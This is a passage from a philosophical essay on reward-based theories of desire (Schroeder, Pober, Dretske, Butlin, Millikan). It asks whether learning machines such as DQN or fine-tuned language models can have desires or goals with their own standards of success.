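Arpaly and Schroeder compare desire to water. People can recognise water by its look and taste, but it is water because of its chemical composition. Similarly, we recognise desires by the actions, feelings and thoughts they cause. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that one system in the brain, the reward system, causes all of these, and conclude that desires are states of that system.

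They hold that to desire something intrinsically is to "constitute" it as a reward. In Schroeder's terms, a person desires something if her brain is organised so that representing it, in perception or thought, contributes to a reward signal of the kind that drives learning. The desire is this organisation, not the signal, so the player wants to win even while she is asleep. Pober compares such a state to a light bulb connected to a switch, which stays connected whether or not anyone has turned it on.

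The word "contributes" matters because the learning signal is the prediction error, not the reward itself. Suppose a win is worth 1 to a player who is certain to beat a beginner. She expects 1 and receives 1, so the signal is 0. She still desires the win, and it still contributes to the signal by offsetting the 1 she expected, because the signal would have been −1 if she had failed to win.

The definition covers only intrinsic desires, which Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish from two other kinds. An instrumental desire is for a means, as when the chess player wants a faster internet connection so that she can play. A realizer desire is for something that counts as an instance of what one wants. If she wants to win at chess, she also wants to win tonight's game, which would be an instance of winning rather than a means to it. In their own example, a novice dancer named Juan wants his partner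 to smile, probably because her smile signifies her approval, which he wants for its own sake. They think intrinsic desires and beliefs together explain the other two kinds, so a theory of intrinsic desire is enough.

This division gives a strange result for food. Schroeder classes the desire for food as instrumental because it comes and goes with appetite. On his account, people want food as a means to keeping blood sugar, salt and so on near the setpoints that the brain monitors, and they want that for its own sake. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants the roll, and not just steady blood sugar. The objection is persuasive. Keeping blood sugar steady may well be the function of the child's hunger, but it doesn't follow that this is what she wants. Anyone who derives the player's desire from the purpose of her reward system risks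 the same mistake.

Another objection concerns where desires are located. People with very severe Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine cells, can become completely paralysed. In his chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, Schroeder points out that patients who struggle to act still say the same things about what they have reason to do. He infers that judgements about reasons cannot produce action without the reward system. A review of *In Praise of Desire* grants that all desires may need the dopamine system to produce action, but objects that this does not show they are all located there. Some could come from judgements about what would be best and need the reward system only to produce action. If the player's desire were like this, she would act on it through her reward system, but the desire would have to come from elsewhere.

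### Reward received and reward expected

Schroeder describes the reward system as calculating two quantities. The first is the reward a person is receiving now. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, seems to calculate this from what she perceives and thinks. The second is the reward she expected, which seems to come from part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Schroeder calls this a gut-level expectation, meaning what a person takes for granted or has become jaded about rather than what she consciously believes. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with states of the part of the system that determines received reward. Pober keeps the rest of the theory but identifies desires with states of the part that determines expected reward.

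He illustrates the difference with two meals. Marge has never eaten frog legs and is sure she will hate them. To avoid upsetting her host she tries some, loves them, and orders them on later occasions. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. If a good taste is worth 1, the cases look like this:

| | Reward expected | Reward received | Learning signal | Wanted it beforehand, on the original theory? | Wanted it beforehand, on the revised theory? |
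|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge, frog legs | 0 | 1 | +1 | Yes | No |
| Homer, Milky Way | 1 | 0 | −1 | No | Yes |

The original theory seems to get both cases wrong. Pober admits that its defenders can reply that Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. This is possible, since people don't always know what they want. But it is more natural to say that Marge acquired a desire for frog legs at dinner, and that Homer wanted the Milky Way until he bit into it.

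On the revised theory, to desire something is to expect, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. Pober takes the desire to be the system's standing readiness to respond to signs of the thing. A monkey wants juice if its reward system responds to signs of juice, such as the lights in Schultz's experiments. After Marge first eats frog legs, seeing the words "frog legs" on a menu can raise her expected reward, so from that meal on she wants them.

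Pober's main argument is that desires characteristically cause people to try to get things, and trying comes before getting. The received-reward calculation can respond to frog legs only once they arrive, which is too late to explain why Marge orders them. The expected-reward calculation responds as soon as she sees the menu. So the momentary desire that moves her must be activity in the part of the system that calculates expected reward. Her standing desire is the state that becomes active at such moments, so it must belong to that part too.

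The last step is the weak point, because a standing desire might influence action without being the state that becomes active. Being rewarded by frog legs could teach Marge to expect them, and that expectation could then move her to order. Schroeder's account of action also complicates the timing. In his example, you walk into your office, see that a new book has arrived and reach for it. The thought that you have received a book produces a reward signal, which helps release the movement of your arm. The reward comes before the action because the news of the book's arrival is already rewarding. Pober could reply that the sight of the book is only a sign of the reward to come. He and Schroeder would then disagree about whether good news is a reward or a prediction of one, and the timing alone wouldn't show who is right.

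Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected the expected-reward version, arguing that a desire can't be a prediction because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. Pober answers with the philosopher Bence Nanay's distinction between what a mental state represents and what its owner should do with it. Someone can believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be, and the belief and the desire have the same content. If it rains, she should give up the belief, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, she could use it to satisfy the desire. On this view, a desire can have the content of a prediction as long as it plays a different role.

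This shows that desires and beliefs can share their content, but Homer's case still poses a difficulty. He wanted a Milky Way and got one, so his desire was satisfied, but his expectation that it would be rewarding turned out false. Even if the desire and the expectation are the same brain state, two standards apply to it, and it can meet one while failing the other. The learning signal measures only whether an outcome was as rewarding as expected, not whether the person got what she wanted. A defender of the evolved-source claim who wants to derive the standard for the player's desire from this signal would have to explain how a standard for predictions becomes a standard for winning.

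The choice between the theories also affects how much we should blame addicts. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, we think less badly of someone who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine than of someone who does it to watch a football match. They explain this by noting that addictive drugs make the reward system expect far more reward than it will receive, so the addict's motivation is stronger than the desire itself. In their view, only the desire reflects badly on the addict. This explanation fails on Pober's theory, because the inflated expectation is the desire.

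### What this means for the content of desires

On the original theory, a person wants what her brain would register as rewarding if she got it. Inborn circuits do much to determine whether water or calories register as rewarding. Learning can teach her where to find water and which signs to follow, but it gives her a new intrinsic desire only if it changes what her brain registers as rewarding. Her desires therefore stay fairly close to what the reward system was built to treat as a reward.

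Schroeder allows that people can acquire new intrinsic desires. He describes the responses of the orbitofrontal cortex as fairly stable but not immutable, and one of his examples of an intrinsic desire is for the Montreal Canadiens to win the Stanley Cup, which nobody is born wanting. He holds that reward signals help to produce new desires, and that a learned desire is intrinsic once its object can produce reward signals independently of the things that first came with it. The player's desire meets this condition if winning has become a reward for her in its own right, as Rigoli thinks learned values can.

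The revised theory requires less of learning. For example, a player wants to win if the opening screen of a chess site makes her reward system expect reward from winning. Experience produces such expectations, and they can be mistaken. Suppose winning stopped being rewarding last month without her noticing. She still wants to win on the revised theory, but on the original theory she wants at most something she associates with winning, such as company. However, each unrewarding win lowers the expectation, just as each trial without juice lowered the value of the light, so the reward she receives eventually limits what she can go on wanting.

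Pober's fuller statement of his theory leaves less room for learning than Homer's case suggests. It describes the things people desire as directly rewarding stimuli, except for those they don't yet know they will like, such as Marge's frog legs. Taken strictly, this would exclude the Milky Way, because it no longer rewards Homer. The shorter formula, that to desire something is to expect reward from it, handles his case better. But it also makes the theory depend more on the brain actually storing expectations of future reward, which the backward-looking account of dopamine puts in doubt.

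In both versions, something outside the reward system helps to determine what a desire is about. Schroeder holds that desires get their content from the same perceptual and conceptual capacities as beliefs. The player can want to win at chess because she can think about winning at chess. The connection to her reward system makes this thought a desire, but it doesn't determine that the thought is about chess. This is a difficulty for the evolved-source claim, which says that learned desires have content only because of an evolved reward system. Its defenders could argue that thoughts also need evolved functions to be about anything. But that argument would apply equally to her belief that bishops move diagonally, so it would give the reward system no special role.

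Neither version requires evolution to have built the reward system. Pober defines the system by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation that links them. In humans and other mammals, evolved dopamine circuits do this calculation. But any system that does the same calculation is a reward system whatever its history, just as water is H₂O wherever it came from. Philosophers often test such claims with Swampman, an imaginary exact duplicate of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp. His brain would turn the same inputs into the same learning signals, so the definition allows him to have desires. Someone who thinks he has none needs a further premise, such as that only states with an evolutionary history can represent anything. Schroeder doesn't accept such a premise, and has argued elsewhere that standards can come from how a system is regulated now.

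### Machines that learn from reward

If history doesn't matter, the theory might apply to machines. Haas comes close to this conclusion in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, but doesn't draw it. She proposes that an organism desires something if, below the level of conscious thought, it attributes either reward or expected value to that thing. Counting both lets her include instrumental desires. For someone who wants coffee, drinking it is rewarding, while grinding the beans has expected value because it leads to the drink.

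Haas defines desire only for organisms and does not claim that machines have desires. She notes that researchers design a machine's reward, whereas no one designs an animal's. But her definition doesn't mention where reward comes from, so it excludes machines only because it is limited to organisms. A defender of step 5, the claim that a machine's goal has at most a borrowed standard, would have to justify that limit.

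Tan does take the last step, using the example of an actor-critic program that has to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. One part, the actor, chooses the pushes. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward each push will bring. The critic learns from prediction errors, as the animal did with the light and the juice. If the pole is leaning to the right and a push to the right brings more reward than estimated, the critic raises its estimate, and the actor becomes more likely to push right the next time the pole leans that way. Eventually the program can keep the pole up whichever way it starts to fall.

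For this to count as desire on the reward theory, the program must represent things as rewards, so Tan needs a theory of representation that machines can satisfy. Tan takes one from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Roughly, a system's internal states have content if three conditions hold:

- The system reliably produces some outcome in varied circumstances.
- A process such as natural selection or learning from feedback explains why it does.
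- The system achieves the outcome by using internal states that carry information about the relevant conditions.

The program balances the pole from many positions, learned to do so from feedback, and uses its estimates and errors to improve. Tan concludes that the program treats its reward as a reward and can plausibly be said to have desires. The Swampman case supports this argument because, if he tried an apple, found that it stopped his hunger and then began reaching for apples, learning would explain his behaviour even though he has no evolutionary past.

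One of Tan's supporting arguments is weaker. Tan points out that giving someone a hiking trip she doesn't want fails to reward her, and takes this as evidence that being a reward and being desired are the same thing. An objection to Schroeder in the review of *Three Faces of Desire* applies here too. In everyday speech, a reward is something a person deserves or knowingly works for, whereas in learning theory it is whatever reinforces behaviour. The everyday link between rewards and desires may not hold for the technical sense, which is the only sense in which the program has rewards.

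It is also unclear what the program would desire. The theory requires a representation of some state of affairs, such as the pole being upright, to contribute to the learning signal. Tan describes a critic that calculates the reward from information about the pole. But in the usual framework, as Haas explains, the environment passes the reward to the agent. A program can learn from a reward number supplied this way without representing what the number is for. It might then desire an upright pole, the number, or nothing definite. Engineers could avoid this problem by making the program calculate the reward from its own representation of the pole, which is closer to what Schroeder thinks brains do. The objection therefore excludes only some machines.

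Another difficulty is that engineers often turn off a program's learning once it performs well enough. The chess program would play exactly as before, but no position could produce a learning signal in it. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory and Pober's both imply that it would then lose its desire to win. Haas's definition, if we extended it to machines, could still apply, because the program may continue to use its estimates of value to choose moves. The player's brain doesn't stop learning in this way, so on this point the reward theory does separate her from many machines, though not because of evolution.

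Pober also mentions, without pursuing it, a version of the radio case in which turning on radios does produce the right signal in the man's reward system, but nothing else about him changes. The reward theory seems to imply that he now wants to turn on radios. If that still sounds wrong, a reward signal isn't enough for desire, and much the same is true of the pole-balancing program. Döring and Eker's suggestion would explain why, since neither the man nor the program makes wider plans.

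A related worry comes up in debates about whether machines could have interests. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many philosophers who base welfare on satisfied desires count only "genuine" desires, to exclude certain compulsions. If genuine desires require conscious experience, a machine without it might have no welfare. But a compulsion can still succeed or fail. If the radio's batteries are dead, the man has failed to turn it on, whether or not he wanted to in the full sense. So a machine's goal could have a standard of success even if it is more like a compulsion than a desire.

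## Dretske's account of how learning gives desires their content

Schroeder developed his theory from an earlier one by the philosopher Fred Dretske. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Dretske held that desires determine what drives reward-based learning, but he did not offer a complete theory of desire. His *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is mainly about belief, and argues that an animal's internal states come to be about things through the animal's own learning, not through the evolution of its species. This seems to favour the parity argument, because machines learn too. But an animal can learn from reward only if something already rewards it, and Dretske's theory has to account for that.

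### How a bird comes to represent red pellets

Butlin explains the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a state, C, when a red pellet is in view. At first C has no special connection to anything the bird does. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at some red pellets, and they taste good. This reward strengthens the connection between C and pecking, until the sight of a red pellet makes the bird peck.

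In Dretske's terms, C indicated red pellets from the start, because it was correlated with them. Indication is common and doesn't require a mind. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) gives the example of an unusually wide tree ring, which indicates that the tree grew well that year. But C becomes a representation only when reward connects it to pecking because of what it indicates, a process Dretske calls recruitment. Once recruited, C has the function of indicating red pellets, and it can fail to do so. *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson, 1996) describes a cat that learned as a kitten to run to her dish at the sound of food being poured. If she comes running when someone pours marbles, the state in her brain has misrepresented the marbles as food.

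Dretske relies on the animal's past because he wants content to help explain behaviour. Lockery and Stich illustrate his idea with a thermostat that opens a friend's garage door on hot days. The heat explains why the door opens now, but not why someone wired the thermostat to the door instead of the furnace. Similarly, a pellet explains why the bird pecks now, while its history of reward explains why C leads to pecking and not to flight. Dretske thinks beliefs and desires explain behaviour the way the history of the wiring explains why heat opens the door.

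Some physiological evidence supports recruitment. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, and pulls harder after a shock to the tail. Lockery and Stich report experiments that paired the shock with activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons. The slug's response grew for that neuron but not for an unpaired one, so reinforcement had selected the connection from the neuron that signalled the shock. The experiments show that something like recruitment happens, but not what the recruited state is about.

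Lockery and Stich doubt that recruitment can settle what a state represents. A bird that eats a foul-tasting monarch butterfly soon learns to avoid monarchs, and it then also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but taste fine. The state that makes the bird turn away is correlated with monarchs, with foul-tasting monarchs, and with monarchs and viceroys together. Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske has to choose the foul-tasting monarchs, because only they punished the bird. But then a rat that gets food only sometimes when it presses a lever under a light would represent only the flashes that came with food, when surely it learned about the light. If the state instead represents everything that triggers it, the state can never be wrong.

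Dretske can fairly reply that nothing in the flashes the rat sees separates those that came with food from the rest, so the light explains why the connection formed. The butterfly case is harder for him because the foul-tasting butterflies do differ from the others. Richardson argues that a fuller analysis of functions solves the problem, but recruitment alone seems to leave several contents possible.

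Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, raises a problem of timing. C gets its function by coming to cause pecking, so its function cannot have made it cause pecking; the earlier correlation did. Ludwig also finds it implausible that we ask about someone's distant past when we ask for his reasons. If you were convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what he did by what he wanted. These objections damage Dretske's view of explanation more than his view of content, because learning could still give C its content even if that content never caused any pecking.

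### The desire behind the learning

None of this would happen if the bird didn't care how pellets taste. Ludwig reports that Dretske identifies a "pure desire" for a result with a kind of receptivity to reward, a tendency to strengthen certain connections. If a movement brings about the result while an indicator is active, the connection between the indicator and the movement grows stronger. On this account, the bird wants tasty food if it is in a condition in which tasty food would strengthen whatever behaviour led to it.

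An instrumental desire, such as the player's wish for a faster internet connection, depends on a belief about what the connection will help her get. Pure desires don't depend on such beliefs, but they need not be inborn, because the definition concerns what a reward does to the animal now, not how it came to have that effect. If winning in itself now strengthens the player's tendency to make the moves that led to it, she has a pure desire to win, even though she wasn't born with it.

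However, not every pure desire can come from learning by reward. Sweets may have made winning rewarding for the player, but if she had learned to like sweets by reward too, something else must already have been rewarding to her. So some things must be rewarding without having to be learned. In animals, evolution presumably supplied these rewards. The sea slug, for example, doesn't have to learn that a shock to the tail is bad.

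Under Dretske's definition, evolution can explain why the bird has its first desires, but not what they are desires for. This matters because the evolved-source claim looks strongest for these first desires, since every learned desire would rest on them. Suppose a chance mutation makes one chick find the taste of chalk rewarding. Natural selection has never favoured eating chalk, and it may soon remove this chick. Yet chalk strengthens the behaviour that leads to it, so the chick has a pure desire for chalk. An experimenter could discover this without knowing about the chick's ancestors.

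A defender of the evolved-source claim can reply that the definition is too vague without evolution. A pellet brings a sweet taste, then a full stomach, then energy, and the bird might want any of these. Ludwig points out that the tendency Dretske describes responds only to stimuli close to the animal, such as the taste on its tongue. If the bird wanted the taste, it got what it wanted even when the pellet was sweet but had no food value. To say the bird was cheated, we would have to say what the taste is for, and the obvious answer is that ancestors who liked sweet things were better fed.

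A dissertation, *Dretske and Socrates* (1990), develops the theory towards the related thesis that all desire is for homeostasis, the body's balance. This invites the objection that Schroeder met over the hungry child, who seems to want the roll and not steady blood sugar. It is also hard to see which balance the player restores by winning at midnight. Bringing in evolution makes the content of the bird's desire more definite, but that content may not be what the bird wants. It also abandons Dretske's definition, because it replaces what does reinforce behaviour with what reinforcement is supposed to achieve.

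The evolved reward doesn't fix what the bird's other states represent, either. A liking for sweet things led the bird to represent red pellets because the red ones were sweet. If the blue ones had been sweet, the same liking would have recruited a state that indicates blue pellets. So even in Dretske's simplest case, what an animal learns to represent depends on its surroundings as well as its inherited rewards.

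### Why learning, and not evolution or design?

Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, challenged Dretske's requirement that learning make the connection. According to Butlin, the challenge is that it isn't clear why evolution or a designer couldn't make it just as well. For example, an engineer connects a thermostat to a furnace because part of the thermostat indicates the temperature. Dennett was sympathetic to such comparisons because he held that human minds get their meaning from natural selection much as robots get theirs from engineers.

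One reply is that without the learning requirement, far too many things would count as agents. Thermostats would, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discusses whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state of the plant must track the season and cause the change, but few people would say that the plant acts on a belief about summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows that people are reluctant to call plants agents but doesn't explain what learning adds. He suggests that learning might make a system more autonomous, meaning less dependent on the information that shaped it at the start. He grants that a full defence would need more, and accepts the requirement for the sake of argument.

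Richardson's exposition suggests a more specific role for learning. Some ocean bacteria in the north swim towards magnetic north, which takes them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. It's unclear whether their magnetic sense represents north or safe water. A light sensor wouldn't settle this, because the bacterium might then represent "north or less light". But an animal that learns can keep adding new signs of the same danger. Because the list of signs changes while the danger stays the same, Dretske concludes that the animal represents the danger rather than the list.

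This is a good reason to think that learning makes content more definite, but it doesn't show that evolution and design provide none. It also does less to settle the content of desires. As a bird learns new ways to find food, both the food and its sweet taste stay the same, so we still can't tell which of them the bird wants. Dennett's challenge therefore still counts against the claim that content requires learning, but the parity argument needs only the weaker claim that learning is enough.

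### Dretske's argument against artificial intelligence

Dretske's 1993 paper *Can Intelligence Be Artificial?* uses the learning requirement to argue that artificial intelligence is impossible. As Butlin summarises the argument in a footnote, genuine intelligence has to come from learning, and nothing artificial can be the product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, which are networks of simple units like today's neural networks.

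The argument works well against a thermostat because, as Lockery and Stich observe, an engineer with beliefs and goals wired it up, so its wiring can't help explain where beliefs and goals come from. But nobody wired the chess program to protect its king. Its engineers wrote a learning procedure and a table of three scores, and the connections that protect the king survived training because of their effects. Although people built the program, it doesn't follow that its connections are artificial in the sense that matters to Dretske, which is that people, rather than learning, put them there.

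Dretske could object that the engineers decided what would count as reward for the program, whereas the experimenters who trained a rat to press a lever under a light used a hunger the rat already had. This is a better objection than that the engineers arranged the training, because the experimenters arranged the rat's training too, and Dretske takes that rat as a model of how beliefs form. If it matters who or what made the reward rewarding, it matters for desire. But Dretske's definition gives this no obvious importance, because a pure desire depends only on what the reward does.

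*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply in the same journal, questions whether a machine needs to acquire its internal states through experience. It distinguishes acquiring a state that already represents something from having a state that later comes to represent something. Engineers could then install states that are "destined" to represent particular things once the machine is in use. A robot might leave the factory with a state that will represent stairs after the robot has dealt with a few. If this is possible, a built-in state can still get its content from interaction with the world, and Dretske's contrast between the artificial and the learned fails.

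### Butlin's amendment

Other critics object that recruitment is too simple a model for a desire like the player's. Ludwig notes that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted him may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. In the same way, the player's desire to win produces different moves in different positions. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues that even if Dretske's theory can explain single pieces of behaviour, it has trouble with longer sequences whose parts make sense only as steps towards a goal. A sacrifice in chess is such a step, since by itself it just loses a piece.

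Butlin's amendment makes such sequences central, though he argues for it differently. He starts from Dretske's three conditions for action: an internal state is correlated with some feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets all three conditions but doesn't seem to pursue anything. AlexNet learned from correct labels to sort images into 1,000 categories. It developed patterns of activity correlated with pandas, for example, and training made those patterns produce the output "panda" because of that correlation.

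He compares AlexNet with DQN, a program from about the same time that learned to play Atari video games as well as people do. DQN received only the pixels on the screen and the game score. It learned to estimate how much reward would eventually follow each move, using a form of the prediction-error rule that spread value from juice to the light. Suppose one move scores a point at once but leads to no more points, while a detour scores nothing but leads to 10 points on the next move. With a discount factor of 0.9, DQN would come to value the quick point at 1 and the detour at 9. It would take the detour because of what follows, whereas AlexNet's answer about one image doesn't affect which image comes next.

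Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It responds differently to different inputs, and learning is part of the reason why.
- The process that produces these responses is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

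The exact learning method doesn't matter. A program can look ahead through a model of its environment that it has learned, or simply average the total reward that followed each of its past moves. The conditions do exclude several systems that resemble DQN:

| System | Agent, according to Butlin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that receives a complete model of its environment | No | It calculates what to do without learning |
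| A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| A classifier trained to copy DQN's moves | No | Its training rewarded matching the moves, not what they led to |
| DQN after engineers have turned off its learning | Yes | Its moves still result from the right kind of learning |

The copy of DQN could play exactly as DQN does, which shows how much depends on history. On Butlin's account, the chess program in the last row remains an agent after training stops, whereas on the theories of Arpaly and Schroeder and of Pober it would lose its desire to win. Butlin also accepts that the same reasoning applies to human beings, so that Swampman would not be an agent when he first formed, since he would have learned nothing.

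In 2022 Butlin applied the conditions to large language models. A model that has only learned to predict the next word of existing texts is not an agent, because during training its predictions don't affect which words come next. It can later write long passages by adding each word it produces to its own input, but it never learned to choose a word for its effect on what it could write afterwards. Butlin also excludes translation programs that compare whole sentences before choosing one, because the sentence is their output and they don't select it for its effect on later inputs.

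He mentions that developers also fine-tune some language models, such as InstructGPT, by reinforcement learning, but he doesn't say whether this makes them agents. His conditions don't make clear whether a model is an agent if it earns one score for one reply. If each word is an output, early words change the input for later ones, and training can favour them for what they make possible. If the whole reply is the output, the model is more like the program choosing among slot machines. A model that learns from reward over many steps of a task, where each action changes what it reads next, is clearly an agent, for the same reason DQN is.

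### Functions for parts, goals for wholes

Butlin connects agency with standards by distinguishing functions from goals. Both arise when feedback from an environment preserves some features of a system or population and changes others. A feature that lasts because of some effect has the function of producing that effect, so AlexNet's panda patterns have a function, just as a heart does. A goal belongs to a whole system, which must use information about the effects of its outputs in a way that tends to increase later reward. Its actions then succeed or fail according to how much they contribute to that reward, so the chess program's losses count as failures.

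This supports much, but not all, of the parity argument. The goal in Butlin's account is more reward. For the chess program, more reward means more wins. When the player was seven, more reward may have meant more sweets, even if she was already thinking about winning. Butlin says he isn't trying to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. So his account can put the program on a par with an animal learning from reward, but it doesn't show that the program has a desire with the same content as the player's.

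Evolution may also have a role. The example of the man gripping the electric pole showed that something can last because of its effects without having a function, so Butlin needs a reason to treat learning differently. He mostly follows Shea, who holds that learning from feedback is itself a source of functions, and adds that all real learning mechanisms come from natural selection or design. If that origin is only extra support, learning sets the standard by itself, but if it is what distinguishes learning from the man's grip, the standard depends on where the learning mechanism came from.

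Butlin's second condition requires a process that "functions to promote" some kind of feedback, which can be read in two ways. It may mean only that the process tends to increase reward. Swampman would then become an agent once he had learned enough, even though he didn't evolve. Or it may mean that the process is supposed to increase reward. Swampman's brain formed by chance, so on the selected-effects theory its learning process isn't supposed to do anything, and he could learn for fifty years without acquiring a goal. Even this stricter reading would favour people over the chess program only if natural selection, unlike an engineer, can give a process a function that sets a standard for what is learned.

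## The case that learned desires inherit their functions from evolved mechanisms

Natural selection seems able to set a standard for something it never favoured. A chameleon may turn a shade that no chameleon has turned before, and the new colour can still be right or wrong, because the mechanism that produced it evolved to match the animal's colour to whatever it is sitting on. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan treats human desires in a similar way. If she is right, the player's desire to win at chess can have an evolved standard even though no ancestor had that desire. This is the strongest theoretical form of the evolved-source claim, partly because it doesn't require evolution to have fixed what people find rewarding.

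### Functions that depend on circumstances

A heart has the function of doing the same thing all the time, which is to pump blood. The chameleon's pigment mechanism has no single colour to produce. Natural selection favoured earlier mechanisms of this kind because they made the skin match the background, so their function is to produce that match. Millikan calls this a relational function, because it is a function of producing something that stands in a certain relation to something else. (Real chameleons may also change colour to signal to one another, but the example doesn't depend on this.)

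The mechanism that makes a duckling recognise its mother also has a relational function, which is to store the appearance of whichever duck is the mother. If the mother is called Sabatha, the mechanism has the function of storing what Sabatha looks like. If this is Sabatha's first duckling, perhaps no mechanism has had that function before. Millikan compares the mechanism to a copying machine, whose function is to reproduce whatever page someone puts into it. If someone puts in a new drawing, the machine has the function of copying that drawing, even if no machine has copied it before.

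An adapted function is the specific function that a relational function gives a mechanism in particular circumstances. On a brown log, the pigment mechanism has the adapted function of turning the skin brown. Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, describes this as a conditional function whose condition is met. The mechanism is supposed to make the skin brown if the background is brown, and the background is brown. "Adapted" here means adjusted to the circumstances and does not refer to evolutionary adaptation.

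The brown skin has a function too, to hide the chameleon from predators. This function is derived, because the skin gets it from the mechanism that produced it. The mechanism's own function is direct, because it comes from natural selection acting on earlier mechanisms of the same kind.

Millikan's example of the sea otter comes closer to human desires. A young otter learns what to eat from its mother, so its learning mechanism has the relational function of making it eat whatever she eats. If she eats sea urchins, the mechanism produces a state in the pup's brain with the derived function of making it collect and eat sea urchins. In a pup whose mother eats abalone, the same mechanism produces a state with a different function, even if the two pups have identical genes.

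### Three conditions for a derived function

Roloff (2025), in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reconstructs Millikan's definition. Put plainly, a new thing has the derived function of bringing about some effect if it meets three conditions:

- The mechanism that produced it has the function of producing it and also the function of bringing about the effect.
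- The mechanism brings about the effect by first producing the thing.
- The mechanism produced the thing in roughly the way in which such mechanisms worked when they succeeded in the past.

Suppose a honeybee finds nectar southeast of the hive, flies home and dances. In most species, the angle of the dance corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun. The mechanism in the bee that produces the dance has three functions: to produce a dance that corresponds to the location of the nectar and, by means of that dance, to send other bees there and to bring nectar into the hive. If the mechanism has worked in roughly the usual way, the dance has the derived functions of sending bees southeast and bringing in nectar. The dance has failed if the other bees fly west, even if no bee in this lineage has danced at exactly this angle before.

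On this account, a product inherits only the functions that its producer performs by making it. A duck's feathers keep it warm and afloat, but they don't do one by doing the other. Similarly, if a brain system forms desires and separately helps regulate sleep, the desires don't inherit the function of regulating sleep.

The word "roughly" allows for error. Roloff points out that if a belief had to come from a perfectly successful process to count as a belief, there could be no false beliefs. But neither Millikan nor Roloff says how rough the process can be. Roloff thinks the definition even covers desires that a drug produces by releasing dopamine directly. Other defenders of selected effects dispute this.

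### The function of wanting to win

In *Biofunctions*, Millikan applies the scheme to every mechanism that learns from experience, whether by trial and error, imitation or reasoning. Such mechanisms have the relational function of turning certain kinds of experience into certain behaviours, beliefs or desires. She mentions reading, writing and arithmetic as skills whose functions derive from very general learning mechanisms. Chess fits the same pattern:

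| | The bee's dance | The player's desire |
|---|---|---|
| What produced it? | The dance mechanism | The brain's mechanisms for forming desires, including reward learning |
| What is their relational function? | To produce a dance that corresponds to where the nectar is, and so send bees there | To produce desires for whatever has proved rewarding, and so get the person those things |
| What filled this in? | A find of nectar to the southeast | An aunt, a bag of sweets and some early wins |
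| What function does the product have? | To send bees southeast | To bring about wins at chess |

Millikan compares desires to blueprints because their function is to get themselves realised, though they may not do so very often. When the chess player loses, her desire to win has not performed its function. Her desire can have this function even if her ancestors never played chess, as long as they had mechanisms that formed desires from experience and natural selection favoured those mechanisms because the desires often led people to get what they wanted.

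The relational function in the table is a hypothesis. Millikan supports it mainly with a rhetorical question, asking why people would have the capacity to form desires if it weren't biologically normal for desires to be fulfilled, at least under certain conditions. This is a good reason to think that desires in general have the function of bringing about their own fulfilment, but it gives less support to claims about which desires the mechanism is supposed to produce.

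The difference matters because a desire can be fulfilled even when the mechanism that produced it has failed. Millikan counts acquiring harmful desires among the failures of our cognitive systems, along with failing to realise healthy ones. If the player's midnight games are ruining her health, her brain may have gone wrong in giving her such a strong desire to win, but winning still fulfils that desire.

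### How far the functions reach

When the player was seven, winning got her sweets, the sweets gave her sugar, and the sugar gave her energy. For her ancestors, energy helped them survive and have children. Under Roloff's conditions, her desire inherits every later function in this chain that the mechanism had, just as the dance inherits the function of bringing in nectar. If all of these functions determined what she wants, she would want sugar and descendants as well as wins.

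*A Proper Understanding of Millikan* (Kingsbury 2006) illustrates this problem with the desire for something sweet. In the past this desire led people to eat sugar, which nourished them, while the sweet taste was only a side effect. Yet a sugar-free sweet satisfies the desire. Kingsbury follows Millikan in asking which mechanisms use the desire as a representation of how things should be. The digestive system benefits from sugar but doesn't use the desire. The mechanisms for reasoning and action do, for example when they combine it with the belief that there is chocolate in the desk drawer and make the person open the drawer. On this view, the content of a desire is the state of affairs that these mechanisms are supposed to bring about when they use it.

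In the player's case, these mechanisms guide the search for opponents and the choice of moves, so the desire's content seems to be winning, not sugar. The philosopher Jerry Fodor suspected that Millikan can identify a desire's function only by first looking at what the desire is for. Kingsbury replies that this may be how we discover the function, but it doesn't determine what the function is. We also have to guess at the functions of organs, usually from what they do now.

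The reply removes the circularity, but it doesn't make the player's desire precise. Her reasoning would choose many of the same moves if she wanted to feel clever or to raise her rating. It is also unclear what her desire-forming mechanism is supposed to do. There are at least three possibilities:

- If it is supposed to produce desires for things that lead to food and other biological rewards, her desire is supposed to bring about wins and, through them, such rewards.
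- If it is supposed to make people want what those around them value, her desire is supposed to bring about wins and, through them, acceptance or cooperation.
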